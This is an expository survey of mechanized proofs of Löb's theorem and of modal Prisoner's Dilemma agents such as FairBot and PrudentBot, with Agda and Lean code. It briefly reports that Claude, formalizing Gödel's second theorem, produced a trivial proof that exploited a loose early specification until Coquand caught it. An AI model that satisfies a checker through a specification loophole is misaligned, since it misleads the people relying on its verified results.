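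The brackets `⟦ ⟧` give each formula a meaning as an Agda type. An implication becomes a function type, and `box A` becomes the type of proofs of `A`. The interpretation function `eval` turns a proof of a formula into an element of the formula's meaning. If `löb f` is a proof of X, then `eval f` is a function from proofs of X to elements of X's meaning, and `eval` applies that function to `löb f`. The recursion ends because `f` is smaller than `löb f`.

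If we add a formula for "false" whose meaning is Agda's empty type, we can use `eval` to show that the language is consistent. A proof of the false formula would evaluate to an element of the empty type, which has none. This argument assumes that Agda itself is consistent.

The twelve-line language contains no proofs, because its one rule requires an existing proof. Gross and colleagues then add a true formula with a proof and a false formula without one. The true formula is still the only one provable in this larger language, since `löb` needs a proof of an implication and no rule produces one. Their theorem that the language can't prove its own consistency is therefore trivially true.

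However, their proof would still work if someone added more rules, as long as `eval` can handle each rule without examining what it was applied to. They call such an interpretation local. They conclude more generally that if a language of this kind has a local interpretation, it stays consistent when Löb's theorem is added as a rule.

### Why a total language has no self-interpreter

If we read proofs as programs, □X is the type of program texts that produce a result of type X. A program of type □X → X is an interpreter that takes such a text and returns its result. An interpreter for the whole language, written in the language itself, would provide □X → X for every X. By Löb's theorem, the language would then have a program of every type, including the empty type. Gross and colleagues prove this in one line by applying Löb's theorem to the interpreter for the empty type.

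The result is about total languages, in which every program halts. Mathlib's universal machine is not a counterexample, because its programs may run forever. Neither is `eval`, because it is written in Agda, not in the language it interprets. Fω is more puzzling, because it is total and Brown and Palsberg published a self-interpreter for it. Their representation of programs uses the host language's types instead of a separate syntax for types. According to Gross and colleagues, adding Löb's theorem to such a representation requires either a declaration that breaks Agda's rules for datatypes or an operator known to be inconsistent.

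An embedded agent written in a total language of this kind can contain its own source code but has no general way to run that code. In the opposite-action game, the agent that simulated its environment ended up simulating itself forever. That agent can't be written in such a language because the interpreter it needs can't be written there.

### The quine that supplies the fixed point

The twelve-line version takes Löb's theorem as a rule, while a second version proves it in about a hundred lines. The language in the second version has a quotation operation, which turns a proof of A into a proof of □A and accepts only proofs without assumptions, as necessitation requires. It also has rules for distribution and internal necessitation.

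The fixed point comes from a constructor called `Quine`. For any formula φ(v), where v stands for a quoted sentence, `Quine φ` is a sentence equivalent to φ applied to the syntax tree of `Quine φ`. When φ(v) is "if v is provable, then X", `Quine φ` is the sentence Ψ from the nine-step proof. The Agda proof has the same structure as that proof, and its last line applies the proof of Ψ to a quotation of the proof of Ψ.

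Agda accepts this sentence although it rejects a proposition equivalent to Ψ → X. To interpret the quine, `eval` needs the type of proofs of Ψ. Those proofs are syntax trees, and Agda can define their type without interpreting Ψ. If truth replaced provability, Ψ would have to be interpreted before it could be interpreted. Gross and colleagues illustrate this circularity with a Python function that calls itself forever.

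They compare the `Quine` constructor to a Python program that prints its own source code by opening its own file. A third version builds the quine from quotation, like a self-printing program that doesn't read its own file. Such a program contains a template with a gap, and fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template. This causes a problem in a typed language, because the template's type must describe what fits in the gap. What fits there is itself a template with a gap, so its type must also describe what fits in its own gap, and so on forever.

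The solution is to package the template with a description of its gap, which hides the description from the type. When the package is opened, the program compares the description with the expected one and returns a dummy sentence if they differ. The dummy is harmless because the descriptions always match. This version still assumes the quotation function and built-in types of syntax trees. Replacing them with ordinary inductive definitions is the main task the paper leaves open.

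### Prisoner's Dilemma players in the same language

The paper also encodes agents as programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma and can read each other's source code. In its version of the game, two suspects each choose to cooperate by staying silent or defect by confessing. If both cooperate, each spends a year in prison, and if both defect, each spends two. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the cooperator gets three years.

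A player takes its own source code and its opponent's, and returns a sentence that is true exactly when the player cooperates. The type of players is a quine, because it has to refer to the source code of players. `CooperateBot` always returns the true sentence, and `DefectBot` always returns the false one. `FairBot` returns "it is provable that my opponent cooperates with me".

This makes `FairBot` easy to define, but it can't be run because it outputs a sentence instead of a move. A runnable version would have to search for proofs up to some length, which requires a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Gross and colleagues treat this as beyond the paper's scope.

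When `FairBot` plays against a copy of itself, it cooperates if it is provable that it cooperates. That is the assumption □A → A, so by Löb's theorem it does cooperate. The paper leaves the Agda proof for this encoding to the reader. Its appendix proves a related theorem in a simpler language that has Löb's theorem as a rule but no type of players:

$$\text{if }\ \vdash \Box A\to B\ \text{ and }\ \vdash \Box B\to A,\ \text{ then }\ \vdash A\wedge B$$

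For the proof, suppose □A. Internal necessitation gives □□A, the first assumption turns this into □B, and the second turns □B into A. So ⊢ □A → A, and Löb's theorem gives A. The same argument with A and B swapped gives B.

This theorem is about two sentences, A and B, and it describes two players only if the reader takes A to mean "the first player cooperates" and B to mean "the second player cooperates". Agda can't check that reading because the simpler language can't express a general definition of a player.

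### Löb's theorem for arithmetic

In these languages the box is built in. Peano arithmetic has only numbers, so somebody must write a formula Prov(x) that holds when x encodes a provable sentence, and then show that it meets the derivability conditions. Bailitis, Kirst and Forster (2025), in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, do part of this work. They prove that the three conditions and the diagonal lemma imply Löb's theorem, and they derive the diagonal lemma from a version of Church's thesis. It assumes that every Rocq function $f$ on numbers has a formula φ such that, for each number $n$,

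$$\mathrm{PA}\vdash \forall y\,\bigl(\varphi(n,y)\leftrightarrow y=f(n)\bigr)$$

where PA is Peano arithmetic. In other words, arithmetic can prove what every value of $f$ is.

A Rocq function can list all the provable sentences, so the axiom also easily yields a formula Prov(x) such that PA proves Prov(⌜A⌝) exactly when it proves A. This is enough for Gödel's first incompleteness theorem but not for Löb's theorem, because the axiom covers each number separately. If φ is the formula it supplies for "add one", then PA proves φ(3, 4) and φ(100, 101), but Bailitis and colleagues show that the axiom gives no way to prove φ(x, x + 1) for all x at once. Distribution and internal necessitation are general claims of this kind, because they are about all possible proofs.

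A formula can be true of exactly the provable sentences and still violate Löb's theorem. For example, call a sentence *safely provable* if it has a proof that isn't a proof of 0 = 1. If arithmetic is consistent, nothing is a proof of 0 = 1, so the safely provable sentences are exactly the provable ones. But arithmetic can prove that 0 = 1 is not safely provable, because a proof of 0 = 1 that isn't a proof of 0 = 1 is a contradiction. An agent that used this formula would appear to prove its own consistency, although it would only have proved something that follows from how the formula is worded.

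To avoid this, Bailitis and colleagues also define a concrete provability formula in an extension of arithmetic with built-in operations on lists, because a proof is a list of sentences. They prove necessitation and distribution for this formula without extra axioms. Distribution was the hardest to prove, taking about 400 of the project's 2,600 lines. They leave internal necessitation for future work, so the Rocq project has no complete proof of Löb's theorem for a concrete formula.

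Isabelle does have one. Paulson (2013), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, replaced arithmetic with a theory of finite sets whose elements are also finite sets, which makes sentences and proofs simpler to encode. His provability formula already met all three conditions, and Bailitis needed only about 100 more lines to derive Löb's theorem.

### A proof checker that accepted too much

Coquand (2026), in *Auto formalisation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic*, shows how much work a full development in Agda takes. The reported proof is about 50,000 lines long and uses no postulates. The AI system Claude wrote all the Agda code, and Coquand supplied some of the key ideas. For example, he had to tell it to prove by induction *inside* the formal system that the encoding of a number contains no variables. The lecture notes they followed omit this step because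 it is obvious from outside the system.

The development uses a function that takes a number, reads it as a proof, and returns the code of the sentence proved. Gödel's theorem states that if the system proves "this function never returns the code of 0 = 1", it also proves 0 = 1. An early version of the specification required every theorem to appear among the function's outputs but allowed outputs that were not theorems, so a function that sometimes returned the code of 0 = 1 would have satisfied it. For such a function, calculating that output contradicts the premise, and the conclusion follows immediately. Claude found a very short proof along these lines, and Coquand noticed that it had nothing to do with Gödel's theorem.

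Gödel's second theorem is false if "provable" is replaced with "safely provable", and trivially true if provability is defined by Coquand's early function. Agda and Rocq would accept either definition, so a reader has to check the function that decides what counts as a proof, in addition to the system's seventeen axioms and rules, which the paper calls the complete trusted base of the final proof.

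### Shallow and deep embeddings

The failed datatype was a shallow embedding because it used Agda's own propositions as the agent's sentences. `Formula` and `Proof` are a deep embedding, which allows different statements from a shallow one.

A shallow embedding lets us quantify over every proposition of the host language without first defining a syntax. But it can't express that a sentence is undecidable because, as Gross and colleagues point out, "neither A nor its negation is true" is a contradiction. In a deep embedding, we can instead say "there is no proof of A and no proof of its negation", which is an ordinary statement about two types of data.

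Only a deep embedding lets us inspect sentences. Here is a small function (not from the paper) that measures how many levels of reasoning about reasoning a sentence contains:

```agda
depth : Formula → ℕ
depth (A ⇒ B) = depth A ⊔ depth B
depth (box A) = suc (depth A)
```

The depth of an implication is the larger of its two parts' depths, and each box adds one. There is no such function on Agda's own propositions, because Agda programs cannot inspect how a proposition is written.

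A proof in a shallow embedding can be run directly because it is already a program in the host language. A deep embedding needs an `eval` function with a clause for every rule, and Löb's theorem prevents the embedded language from containing its own `eval`.

A shallow embedding doesn't have to collapse provability into truth. The following Lean version, also not from any of these works, represents a sentence as a property of numbers, which we can think of as stages:

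```lean
def Box (A : ℕ → Prop) : ℕ → Prop :=
  fun n => ∀ m < n, A m

theorem lob (A : ℕ → Prop)
    (h : ∀ n, Box A n → A n) : ∀ n, A n := by
  intro n
  induction n using Nat.strongRecOn with
  | ind n ih => exact h n ih
```

`Box A` holds at stage `n` if `A` holds at every earlier stage. Löb's theorem then states that if `Box A` implies `A` at every stage, `A` holds at every stage. This is the principle of strong induction, which the Lean proof uses. If `A` holds at every stage, so does `Box A`, as necessitation requires, but `A` can hold at a single stage without `Box A` holding there. For example, "this is stage 3" is true at stage 3 but false at the stages before it.

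The price is that this box has nothing to do with proofs. We can't ask how long a proof is, hand one to another agent, or check whether an agent has found it. For questions like these we need proofs as data, and the effort depends mostly on how much of the provability machinery we build instead of assuming:

| Formalization | Result | What it assumes or builds on | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues, shortest version | Löb's theorem is a consistent rule | Agda alone | 12 |
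| Gross and colleagues, with a quine | Löb's theorem for a small type theory | the quine and the three conditions, as constructors | about 100 |
| Bailitis and colleagues, in Rocq | Löb's theorem for arithmetic | the three conditions and Church's thesis | 2,600 |
| Bailitis, in Isabelle | Löb's theorem for finite sets | Paulson's proof of Gödel's theorems | about 100 |
| Coquand, in Agda | Gödel's second theorem for recursive arithmetic | Agda alone | about 50,000 |

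A common compromise is to prove theorems for any box that meets the three derivability conditions and to construct a particular box separately. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) does this because working directly with a concrete provability formula is cumbersome. The three conditions alone don't guarantee that the box expresses provability. They also hold if □A is simply "true" for every A, in which case the fixed point Ψ is A itself and Löb's theorem reduces to the claim that A follows from "true implies A". The paper also uses the converse of necessitation, by which the system proves □A only if it proves A. No consistent system meets that condition with a box that is always true.

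## Modal agents in Lean, who cooperate on the strength of proofs of any length

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which two people each submit a program that receives the other program's source code and chooses a move. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither person could gain by submitting a different program.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. In the ordinary game, a player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect. When players instead submit programs that can read each other's source code, two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, but so are two copies of CliqueBot, which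 cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The two copies get 2 each, and a player who switches to a different program faces defection and gets at most 0.

CliqueBot can obtain its own code by Kleene's theorem, but its test for cooperation is very strict. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that two CliqueBots defect against each other if their programmers numbered programs differently. An agent that simulated its opponent would be more tolerant, but two such agents would simulate each other forever. Barasz and colleagues instead let agents act on what they can prove about each other. To formalize this in Lean, we first need a type for agents that take agents as input.

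### The type that Lean rejects

The obvious declaration, with `true` for cooperate and `false` for defect, is:

```lean
inductive Agent where
  | mk : (Agent → Bool) → Agent
```

The type's only constructor turns a function from agents to actions into an agent. Lean rejects this definition because it fails the positivity check. A constructor may take an existing agent or a function that *returns* agents, but not a function that *accepts* agents, because that function would have to be defined on every agent in advance, including the agent the constructor builds from it.

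Without this check, Lean would be inconsistent. Consider a contrarian (this example and the Lean code in the rest of this section come from no published source), which works out how its opponent plays against itself and does the opposite:

```lean
def contrarian : Agent :=
  .mk fun | .mk f => !(f (.mk f))
```

The code unpacks the opponent into its function `f`, applies `f` to the opponent, and negates the result. When the contrarian plays against itself, its move must be the opposite of that same move, which is a contradiction.

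Cantor used the same argument to show that a set has more subsets than elements, and it rules out every other plain-function version:

```lean
theorem no_full_type (A : Type) (play : A → A → Bool) :
    ¬ ∀ f : A → Bool, ∃ a, play a = f := by
  intro h
  obtain ⟨c, hc⟩ := h fun a => !(play a a)
  have := congrFun hc c
  simp at this
```

Here `A` is any type of agents, and `play a b` is the move of `a` against `b`. The theorem is that some function from agents to moves is not the behaviour of any agent in `A`. The proof is to suppose a contrarian `c` exists and let it play itself.

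The theorem also applies when agents are program codes. Duclaux and colleagues assume a set of programs that all halt against one another. No such set contains its own contrarian, even though the contrarian's behaviour can be programmed if `play` can. Any type of agents therefore omits some behaviour.

### Putting off the self-reference

Guarded recursion permits some circular definitions by delaying the self-reference by one step. For every type T it adds a type ▷T, read "later T", whose elements become available at the next step. We can turn any element of T into an element of ▷T, but we can't convert it back. A definition may refer to itself as long as each reference is under a ▷. Agda has an experimental option for this, while in Lean we would have to build the steps by hand.

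Agents could then satisfy the equation

$$\mathrm{Agent}\;\cong\;(\triangleright\mathrm{Agent}\to\mathrm{Answer})$$

where ≅ means that the elements of the two types match up. The contrarian no longer leads to a contradiction, because it finds out what its opponent does only later, which is too late to answer with the opposite now.

If an agent's answer must be an ordinary action, returned immediately, the agent can't use an opponent that only becomes available later. In the standard model of guarded recursion, the equation's solution then contains just two agents, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. So the answer must be allowed to come later too, for example as a computation that can take more steps before it returns an action. The contrarian is then a valid agent, which runs forever against itself. Unfortunately, an agent that simulates its opponent and copies the result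 also runs forever against itself.

The answer could also be a proposition that may hold at some steps and fail at others. An agent can then answer "one step later, my opponent cooperates with me". Against a copy of itself, this agent cooperates at every step by the basic principle of guarded recursion:

$$(\triangleright A\to A)\to A$$

This is Löb's theorem with ▷ in place of □. But A → ▷A also holds for every A, and the previous section showed that A → □A can't hold for every A if □ means provability. So guarded recursion solves the typing problem, but its agents don't act on proofs.

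### Agents as formulas

Barasz and colleagues define an agent as a formula of Peano arithmetic (PA) with one free variable. If X and Y are agents, X(Y) is the sentence formed by substituting Y's Gödel number for X's variable. X cooperates with Y if this sentence is true and defects if it is false. Because formulas are data, the definition passes the positivity check, and any agent can receive any other, including itself. The contrarian is not among these agents because, as Tarski proved, no arithmetical formula defines truth for all arithmetical sentences.

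Every match has an outcome, though perhaps one that nobody can determine, since an agent may be a formula whose truth no one can settle. Barasz and colleagues therefore concentrate on agents that depend on their opponents only through provability. One of these is FairBot, from the previous section. If [X(Y)] means "X cooperates with Y", its definition becomes

$$[\mathrm{FB}(X)]\leftrightarrow\Box[X(\mathrm{FB})]$$

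where the box means provability in PA. If PA is sound, nobody can exploit FairBot, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 where it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious flaw. Their (admittedly facetious) example is a cold virus that "cooperates" by not making its host sicker, a favour that nobody feels obliged to return by spreading it. Their improved agent is PrudentBot:

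$$[\mathrm{PB}(X)]\leftrightarrow\Box[X(\mathrm{PB})]\wedge\Box\bigl(\neg\Box\bot\to\neg[X(\mathrm{DB})]\bigr)$$

DB is DefectBot, which always defects, and ⊥ is a false sentence, so ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with X if both PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot and PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent proves that X defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot needs the extra axiom because an agent such as FairBot defects only when no proof of cooperation exists, and PA can't prove that anything is unprovable without proving its own consistency.

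In a *modal agent*, every statement about the opponent's behaviour must be inside a box, as it is in these two formulas. Dependent types can enforce this:

```lean
inductive Fml : Bool → Type where
  | bot   {b : Bool} : Fml b
  | imp   {b : Bool} : Fml b → Fml b → Fml b
  | and   {b : Bool} : Fml b → Fml b → Fml b
  | box   {b : Bool} : Fml true → Fml b
  | opp   : Fml true
  | oppDB : Fml true

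def fairBot : Fml false := .box .opp

def prudentBot : Fml false :=
  .and (.box .opp)
    (.box (.imp (.imp (.box .bot) .bot) (.imp .oppDB .bot)))
```

`Fml true` is the type of formulas that may appear inside a box, and `Fml false` is the type of complete agents. The constructors stand for falsehood, implication, "and", the box, "my opponent cooperates with me", and "my opponent cooperates with DefectBot". The last two belong only to `Fml true`, so an agent can't use them until a `box` surrounds them. (The general definition allows any simpler modal agents in DefectBot's place.)

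This rule gives each match exactly one outcome. Without boxes, two agents that copy each other's move could both cooperate or both defect, and a copier has no consistent outcome against an agent that does the opposite of its opponent. Barasz and colleagues object to an earlier proposal by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge on these grounds. With boxes, a theorem of provability logic guarantees that the two formulas have a joint solution and that PA proves any two solutions equivalent.

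### FairBot meets FairBot

As the previous section showed, Löb's theorem implies that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. Barasz and colleagues, who credit Vladimir Slepnev with this result, also give a proof that applies the theorem once to both players together. Let p be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates" and q the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates". By FairBot's definition, p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p. If p ∧ q is provable, then p and q are each provable, so □p and □q hold, which give q and p. PA therefore proves □(p ∧ q) → (p ∧ q), and by Löb's theorem it proves p ∧ q.

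The proof doesn't assume that the two agents are the same, so they can be written in different programming languages and even rely on incompatible formal systems. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA plus "PA is inconsistent" cooperates with one that uses PA plus "PA is consistent", because everything required for the argument is provable in PA alone.

### Computing a match world by world

We can use a Kripke frame to determine the outcome of a match between modal agents without finding a proof. A Kripke frame is a set of worlds with a relation specifying which worlds are visible from each world, and □A is true at a world if A is true at every world visible from it. For a match, we can use worlds 0, 1, 2 and so on, with only the lower-numbered worlds visible from each. On this frame, □ is the `Box` of the previous section, with its stages as worlds.

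World 0 sees nothing, so every box is true there, even □⊥, as if PA were inconsistent. At higher worlds PA is consistent, then PA plus the statement of its consistency is consistent too, and so on. Because an agent's formula mentions its opponent only inside boxes, its move at any world depends only on lower worlds, and we can fill in a table from left to right (C for cooperate, D for defect):

| Agent | Opponent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Outcome |
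|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | FairBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot | DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot | DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot | FairBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot | PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot | CooperateBot | C | C | D | D | D |

The outcome is the value the row settles on. A forum post with the same title as the paper, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, explains that this is because the outcomes that count are those in which PA is consistent, PA plus the statement that PA is consistent is also consistent, and so on.

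In the last row, PrudentBot's first condition holds at every world because CooperateBot always cooperates. Its second condition requires that the opponent defect against DefectBot at every visible world where PA is consistent. This is vacuously true at worlds 0 and 1, which see no such world. World 2 sees world 1, where CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects from world 2 on. This agrees with the paper, which proves the defection in PA extended by two consistency axioms.

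A box that becomes false stays false at all higher worlds, and the values of all the boxes at one world determine their values at the next. So once no box changes between two neighbouring worlds, none will change again, and the row has settled. The boxes compared must include those in matches against third parties. A repeated move isn't enough to show that a row has settled, since PrudentBot's row against CooperateBot begins with two Cs and then changes to D. Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that computes outcomes and used it to check the results.

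The same method shows why PrudentBot needs the extra axiom. If we drop "¬□⊥ →" from its definition, the new agent's row against DefectBot is still C, D, D. But because of the C at world 0, "it provably defects against DefectBot" is now false from world 1 onwards, so it defects against itself in those worlds.

A contrarian that cooperates when PA proves that its opponent defects is also a modal agent. Against itself, its row is C, D, D, so it defects. This is not a paradox, because PA can't prove that the contrarian defects.

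In Lean, FairBot's match with another FairBot takes only a few lines, using `Box` and `lob` from the previous section:

```lean
theorem fair_fair (p q : ℕ → Prop)
    (hp : ∀ n, p n ↔ Box q n) (hq : ∀ n, q n ↔ Box p n) :
    ∀ n, p n ∧ q n :=
  lob (fun n => p n ∧ q n) fun n h =>
    ⟨(hp n).2 fun m hm => (h m hm).2,
     (hq n).2 fun m hm => (h m hm).1⟩
```

The hypotheses are the definitions of the two FairBots, and the conclusion is that both cooperate at every world. One can also prove such claims by showing that no frame makes their negation true, as *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* does for a variant of FairBot.

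### Theorems about all agents, or all modal agents

Barasz and colleagues prove that modal agents respond only to behaviour. If PA proves that two agents make the same move against every opponent, then no modal agent treats them differently. CliqueBot can treat such agents differently, so it is not a modal agent. A Lean library whose type of agents contains only modal formulas therefore excludes CliqueBot, the agent that made program equilibrium famous, and any theorem it states "for every agent" covers only modal agents.

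JustBot shows how much weaker a result about modal agents can be than the same result about all programs. It cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates *with FairBot*. FairBot uses the same condition, so the two always make the same move against a given opponent, and no modal agent can exploit JustBot. But an ordinary program can exploit it by cooperating with FairBot's exact source code and defecting against everything else.

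Definitions of rank need the same caution. In the paper, an agent's rank measures how many levels of third parties its formula refers to, so FairBot has rank 0 and PrudentBot has rank 1. By one of the paper's theorems, any agent of rank 0 that provably cooperates with FairBot also provably cooperates with CooperateBot, which is why PrudentBot's formula has to refer to DefectBot. In Arbital's *Modal combat*, rank is the largest number of nested boxes. Under this definition, the formula of a rank 0 agent has no boxes, so it can't refer to the opponent and the agent always makes the same move. If a formalization used Arbital's definition in the paper's theorem, the proof would take one line, but the result wouldn't explain why PrudentBot's formula has to refer to DefectBot.

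No agent does best against every opponent, because an opponent can cooperate with everyone except that agent. This remains true when all opponents are modal agents. If two modal agents behave differently against some modal opponent, another modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Modal agents called WaitFairBots cooperate only if given enough consistency axioms. No modal agent that defects against DefectBot reaches mutual cooperation with any WaitFairBot that requires sufficiently many of these axioms. The paper leaves open whether a weaker notion of optimality is worth having.

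### From boxes to arithmetic

So far the worlds have been a calculating device. The link to real proofs is a modal logic called GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its rules are ordinary propositional logic, necessitation, distribution, and Löb's theorem as an axiom. A *translation* of a modal formula replaces each variable with a sentence of arithmetic, and each box with the formula for "PA proves". Then

$$\mathrm{GL}\vdash\varphi\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathrm{PA}\vdash\varphi^{*}\ \text{ for every translation }\varphi^{*}$$

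The left-to-right direction, arithmetical soundness, is the easier one and is enough to establish every outcome in the table. GL derives that FairBot cooperates with itself, so PA proves it. GL also derives that if PA is consistent, FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA therefore proves this conditional, and since PA is consistent, FairBot does defect.

The direction from right to left is Solovay's arithmetical completeness theorem, which says that GL contains every general law of provability that PA can prove. For example, GL does not derive □(A ∨ B) → □A ∨ □B, because this formula fails at a world that sees two others, one where only A holds and one where only B holds. By Solovay's theorem, there are therefore arithmetical sentences A and B for which PA does not prove the implication.

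Solovay's proof turns the diagram into arithmetic. It defines a process that starts below the frame and goes through all PA proofs in order, moving to a visible world *w* only when it finds a proof that it will not end up at *w*. This definition is circular, but the diagonal lemma makes it legitimate. In reality the process never moves, because otherwise PA would have proved something false about where it ends up. But PA can't refute any of the sentences "the process ends up at *w*", and these sentences reproduce the frame inside arithmetic.

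*Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* reports a complete Lean proof of Solovay's theorem, by Shogo Saitou and Mashu Noguchi. Earlier projects in several proof assistants had covered GL as a modal logic, but Saitou and Noguchi know of none that covered its connection with arithmetic. They finished the proof in April 2025 and had used no AI-generated code up to then, though AI tools contributed to some later proofs. The arithmetic is in their library Foundation, and the modal part is now a separate package, FormalizedFormalLogic's *ProvabilityLogic* (2026).

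Foundation also has a type that fits Barasz and colleagues' agents. Its formula types specify the number of open places, so `ArithmeticSemisentence 1` is the type of arithmetical formulas with exactly one. Defining FairBot in this type takes slightly more than the usual diagonal lemma, because that lemma produces a self-referring *sentence*, and FairBot is a self-referring formula with an open place for the opponent.

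To avoid writing out long derivations inside arithmetic, Saitou and Noguchi show that a sentence holds in every model of the theory and conclude, by Gödel's completeness theorem, that a derivation exists. This argument gives no limit on the derivation's length. That is acceptable for modal agents, which accept proofs of any length, but an agent with a deadline would need a limit.

### Modal logic as data or as Lean propositions

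A. M. Berns's ModalAgents (2026), in the Formalized Agent Foundations library, mechanizes the agents of the 2014 paper in Lean. Duclaux and colleagues call it the closest work to their own, and note that its provability is unbounded, so it has no proof lengths or evaluator.

In any library of this kind, the meaning of the box needs the reader's attention most. If an agent is a modal formula and its outcome is a value on a frame, Lean can check every match without any definition that mentions PA. The assumption that the box stands for provability in PA is then part of the trusted base, unless someone connects the library to a proof of arithmetical soundness.

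Another approach uses Lean's own propositions instead of defining formulas. *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (Benzmüller, 2026) does this in thirty files about Gödel's argument for the existence of God. It represents a modal proposition as a function from worlds to Lean propositions, and uses axioms to supply the worlds and the visibility relation between them. The modules for the logics K, S4 and S5 differ only in their further axioms about visibility, so changing one import changes the logic. Lean's `#print axioms` command shows which of these axioms each theorem uses. For example, Scott's version of the argument needs only the axiom that visibility is symmetric.

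For provability logic, one would start from the module for K, which has no axioms about visibility, and require that visibility be transitive and that there be no infinite sequence of worlds in which each sees the next. S4 and S5 are unsuitable because every world in them sees itself. This makes □A → A valid for every A, and Löb's theorem would then make every formula valid.

This shallow embedding works well for playing out particular matches, such as `fair_fair`, but it admits too many agents, because any function from propositions to propositions counts as one. For example, one such function ignores its opponent and cooperates only at even-numbered worlds. Its row never settles, so it has no outcome, and no modal formula describes it. Benzmüller mentions a similar gap in his own embedding, which admits terms that the modal language lacks. A companion article had to include a check that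 none of the proofs relied on them.

Claims about *all* modal formulas, such as Solovay's theorem, require representing formulas as data. So does the question, raised in the forum post *Is there only one FairBot?*, of whether every rank-0 agent that is unexploitable and cooperates with itself has a formula equivalent to FairBot's.

### What the theorems say about programs that halt

By definition, FairBot defects if no proof exists. A program can't establish by searching that no proof exists, because an unsuccessful search never ends. Against DefectBot, the program would run forever without making a move, whereas FairBot defects according to the theorem. The theorem is about whether a sentence of arithmetic is true, so no program has to run. Arbital's version gives the agent a halting oracle to determine whether a proof exists.

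Suppose FairBot searches both for a proof that its opponent cooperates and for a proof that its opponent defects, and acts on whichever it finds first. It then halts against every program that halts against it, because PA can prove the result of any finished computation. But the argument for self-cooperation no longer works, because it inferred that FairBot cooperates from the existence of a proof that it does. To make that inference, PA would now have to rule out an earlier proof that FairBot defects.

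A program can compute the outcome between two modal agents by filling in the table until the boxes stop changing. It always halts, and its results match the theorems. However, it takes modal formulas as input, while the players in Tennenholtz's game receive source code. To use it on source code, someone would have to prove that the code behaves as a particular modal formula prescribes, and for most programs no such formula exists.

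Barasz and colleagues' own answer is to have agents search only proofs up to some length *N*. They say that all their theorems hold for such agents with the right parameters, and they call their use of unbounded provability a "bait-and-switch". For FairBot against itself, they need only that *N* be large enough. PrudentBot must also prove that another agent's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a bounded agent can't make this easier by moving to a stronger formal system, because it can change only the length of its search.

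## Programs in Lean that search for short proofs about each other

FairBot accepts proofs of any length, so a program that searched for such a proof might never halt. A program that considers only proofs up to some length *k* always halts, but its move depends on how long the shortest suitable proof is. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) introduced a version of Löb's theorem for such programs. It measures proofs in characters instead of lines, because a three-line proof with an enormous first line might not fit on any physical computer.

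*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies two programs of this kind. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is FairBot with a limit on proof length. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. If the length limit *k* is 10 characters, CupodBot cooperates with DefectBot because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short, but if *k* is a billion, it finds a proof and defects.

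Duclaux and colleagues mechanized both programs in Lean, along with a specific proof system for them to search.

### Programs and hypotheses as two types

Their programs form an inductive type, `Prog`, and the statements that programs try to prove form a second one, `Formula`. The following version is simplified, and `branch` is not their name:

```lean
inductive Action where
  | C
  | D

mutual
inductive Prog where
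  | const  (a : Action)
  | self
  | opp
  | sim    (p q : Prog)
  | branch (p : Prog) (a : Action) (yes no : Prog)
  | search (k : Nat) (φ : Formula) (yes no : Prog)

inductive Formula where
  | plays (p q : Prog) (a : Action)
  | eq    (p q : Prog)
  | not   (φ : Formula)
  | imp   (φ ψ : Formula)
  | box   (k : Nat) (φ : Formula)
end
```

`const` plays a fixed action, and `self` and `opp` stand for the two players in the current match. `sim p q` plays whatever `p` would play against `q`. `branch` runs `p`, then continues with `yes` if the result is `a` and `no` otherwise. `search` continues with `yes` if `φ` has a proof of length at most `k` and `no` otherwise. A formula can state that `p` plays `a` against `q`, that `p` and `q` are the same code, or that another formula has a proof of length at most `k`. It can also negate such statements or connect them with "implies".

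In the previous section, Lean rejected a type of agents that contained functions on agents. Here a program refers to its opponent through the placeholder `opp`, which is data, so Lean accepts the declaration. The placeholder `self` also means that a program doesn't have to rebuild its own code by Kleene's theorem. The two programs are now one line each:

```lean
def dupoc (k : Nat) : Prog :=
  .search k (.plays .opp .self .C) (.const .C) (.const .D)

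def cupod (k : Nat) : Prog :=
  .search k (.plays .opp .self .D) (.const .D) (.const .C)
```

`dupoc k` looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. `cupod k` is the same program with the two actions exchanged.

The evaluator is a relation, `EvalGraph n me opp p a`, which holds if `p` plays `a` when run with fuel `n` in a match between `me` and `opp`. The evaluator needs fuel because two programs that simulate each other would otherwise run forever. Once a program has enough fuel to play an action, more fuel doesn't change the action, so the exact amount doesn't matter here.

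For the `search` clause, the evaluator only determines whether a proof exists, and a proof is a finite piece of data that one can check without running the programs it is about. The clause is therefore not circular, even though what a program plays depends on what one can prove about what programs play.

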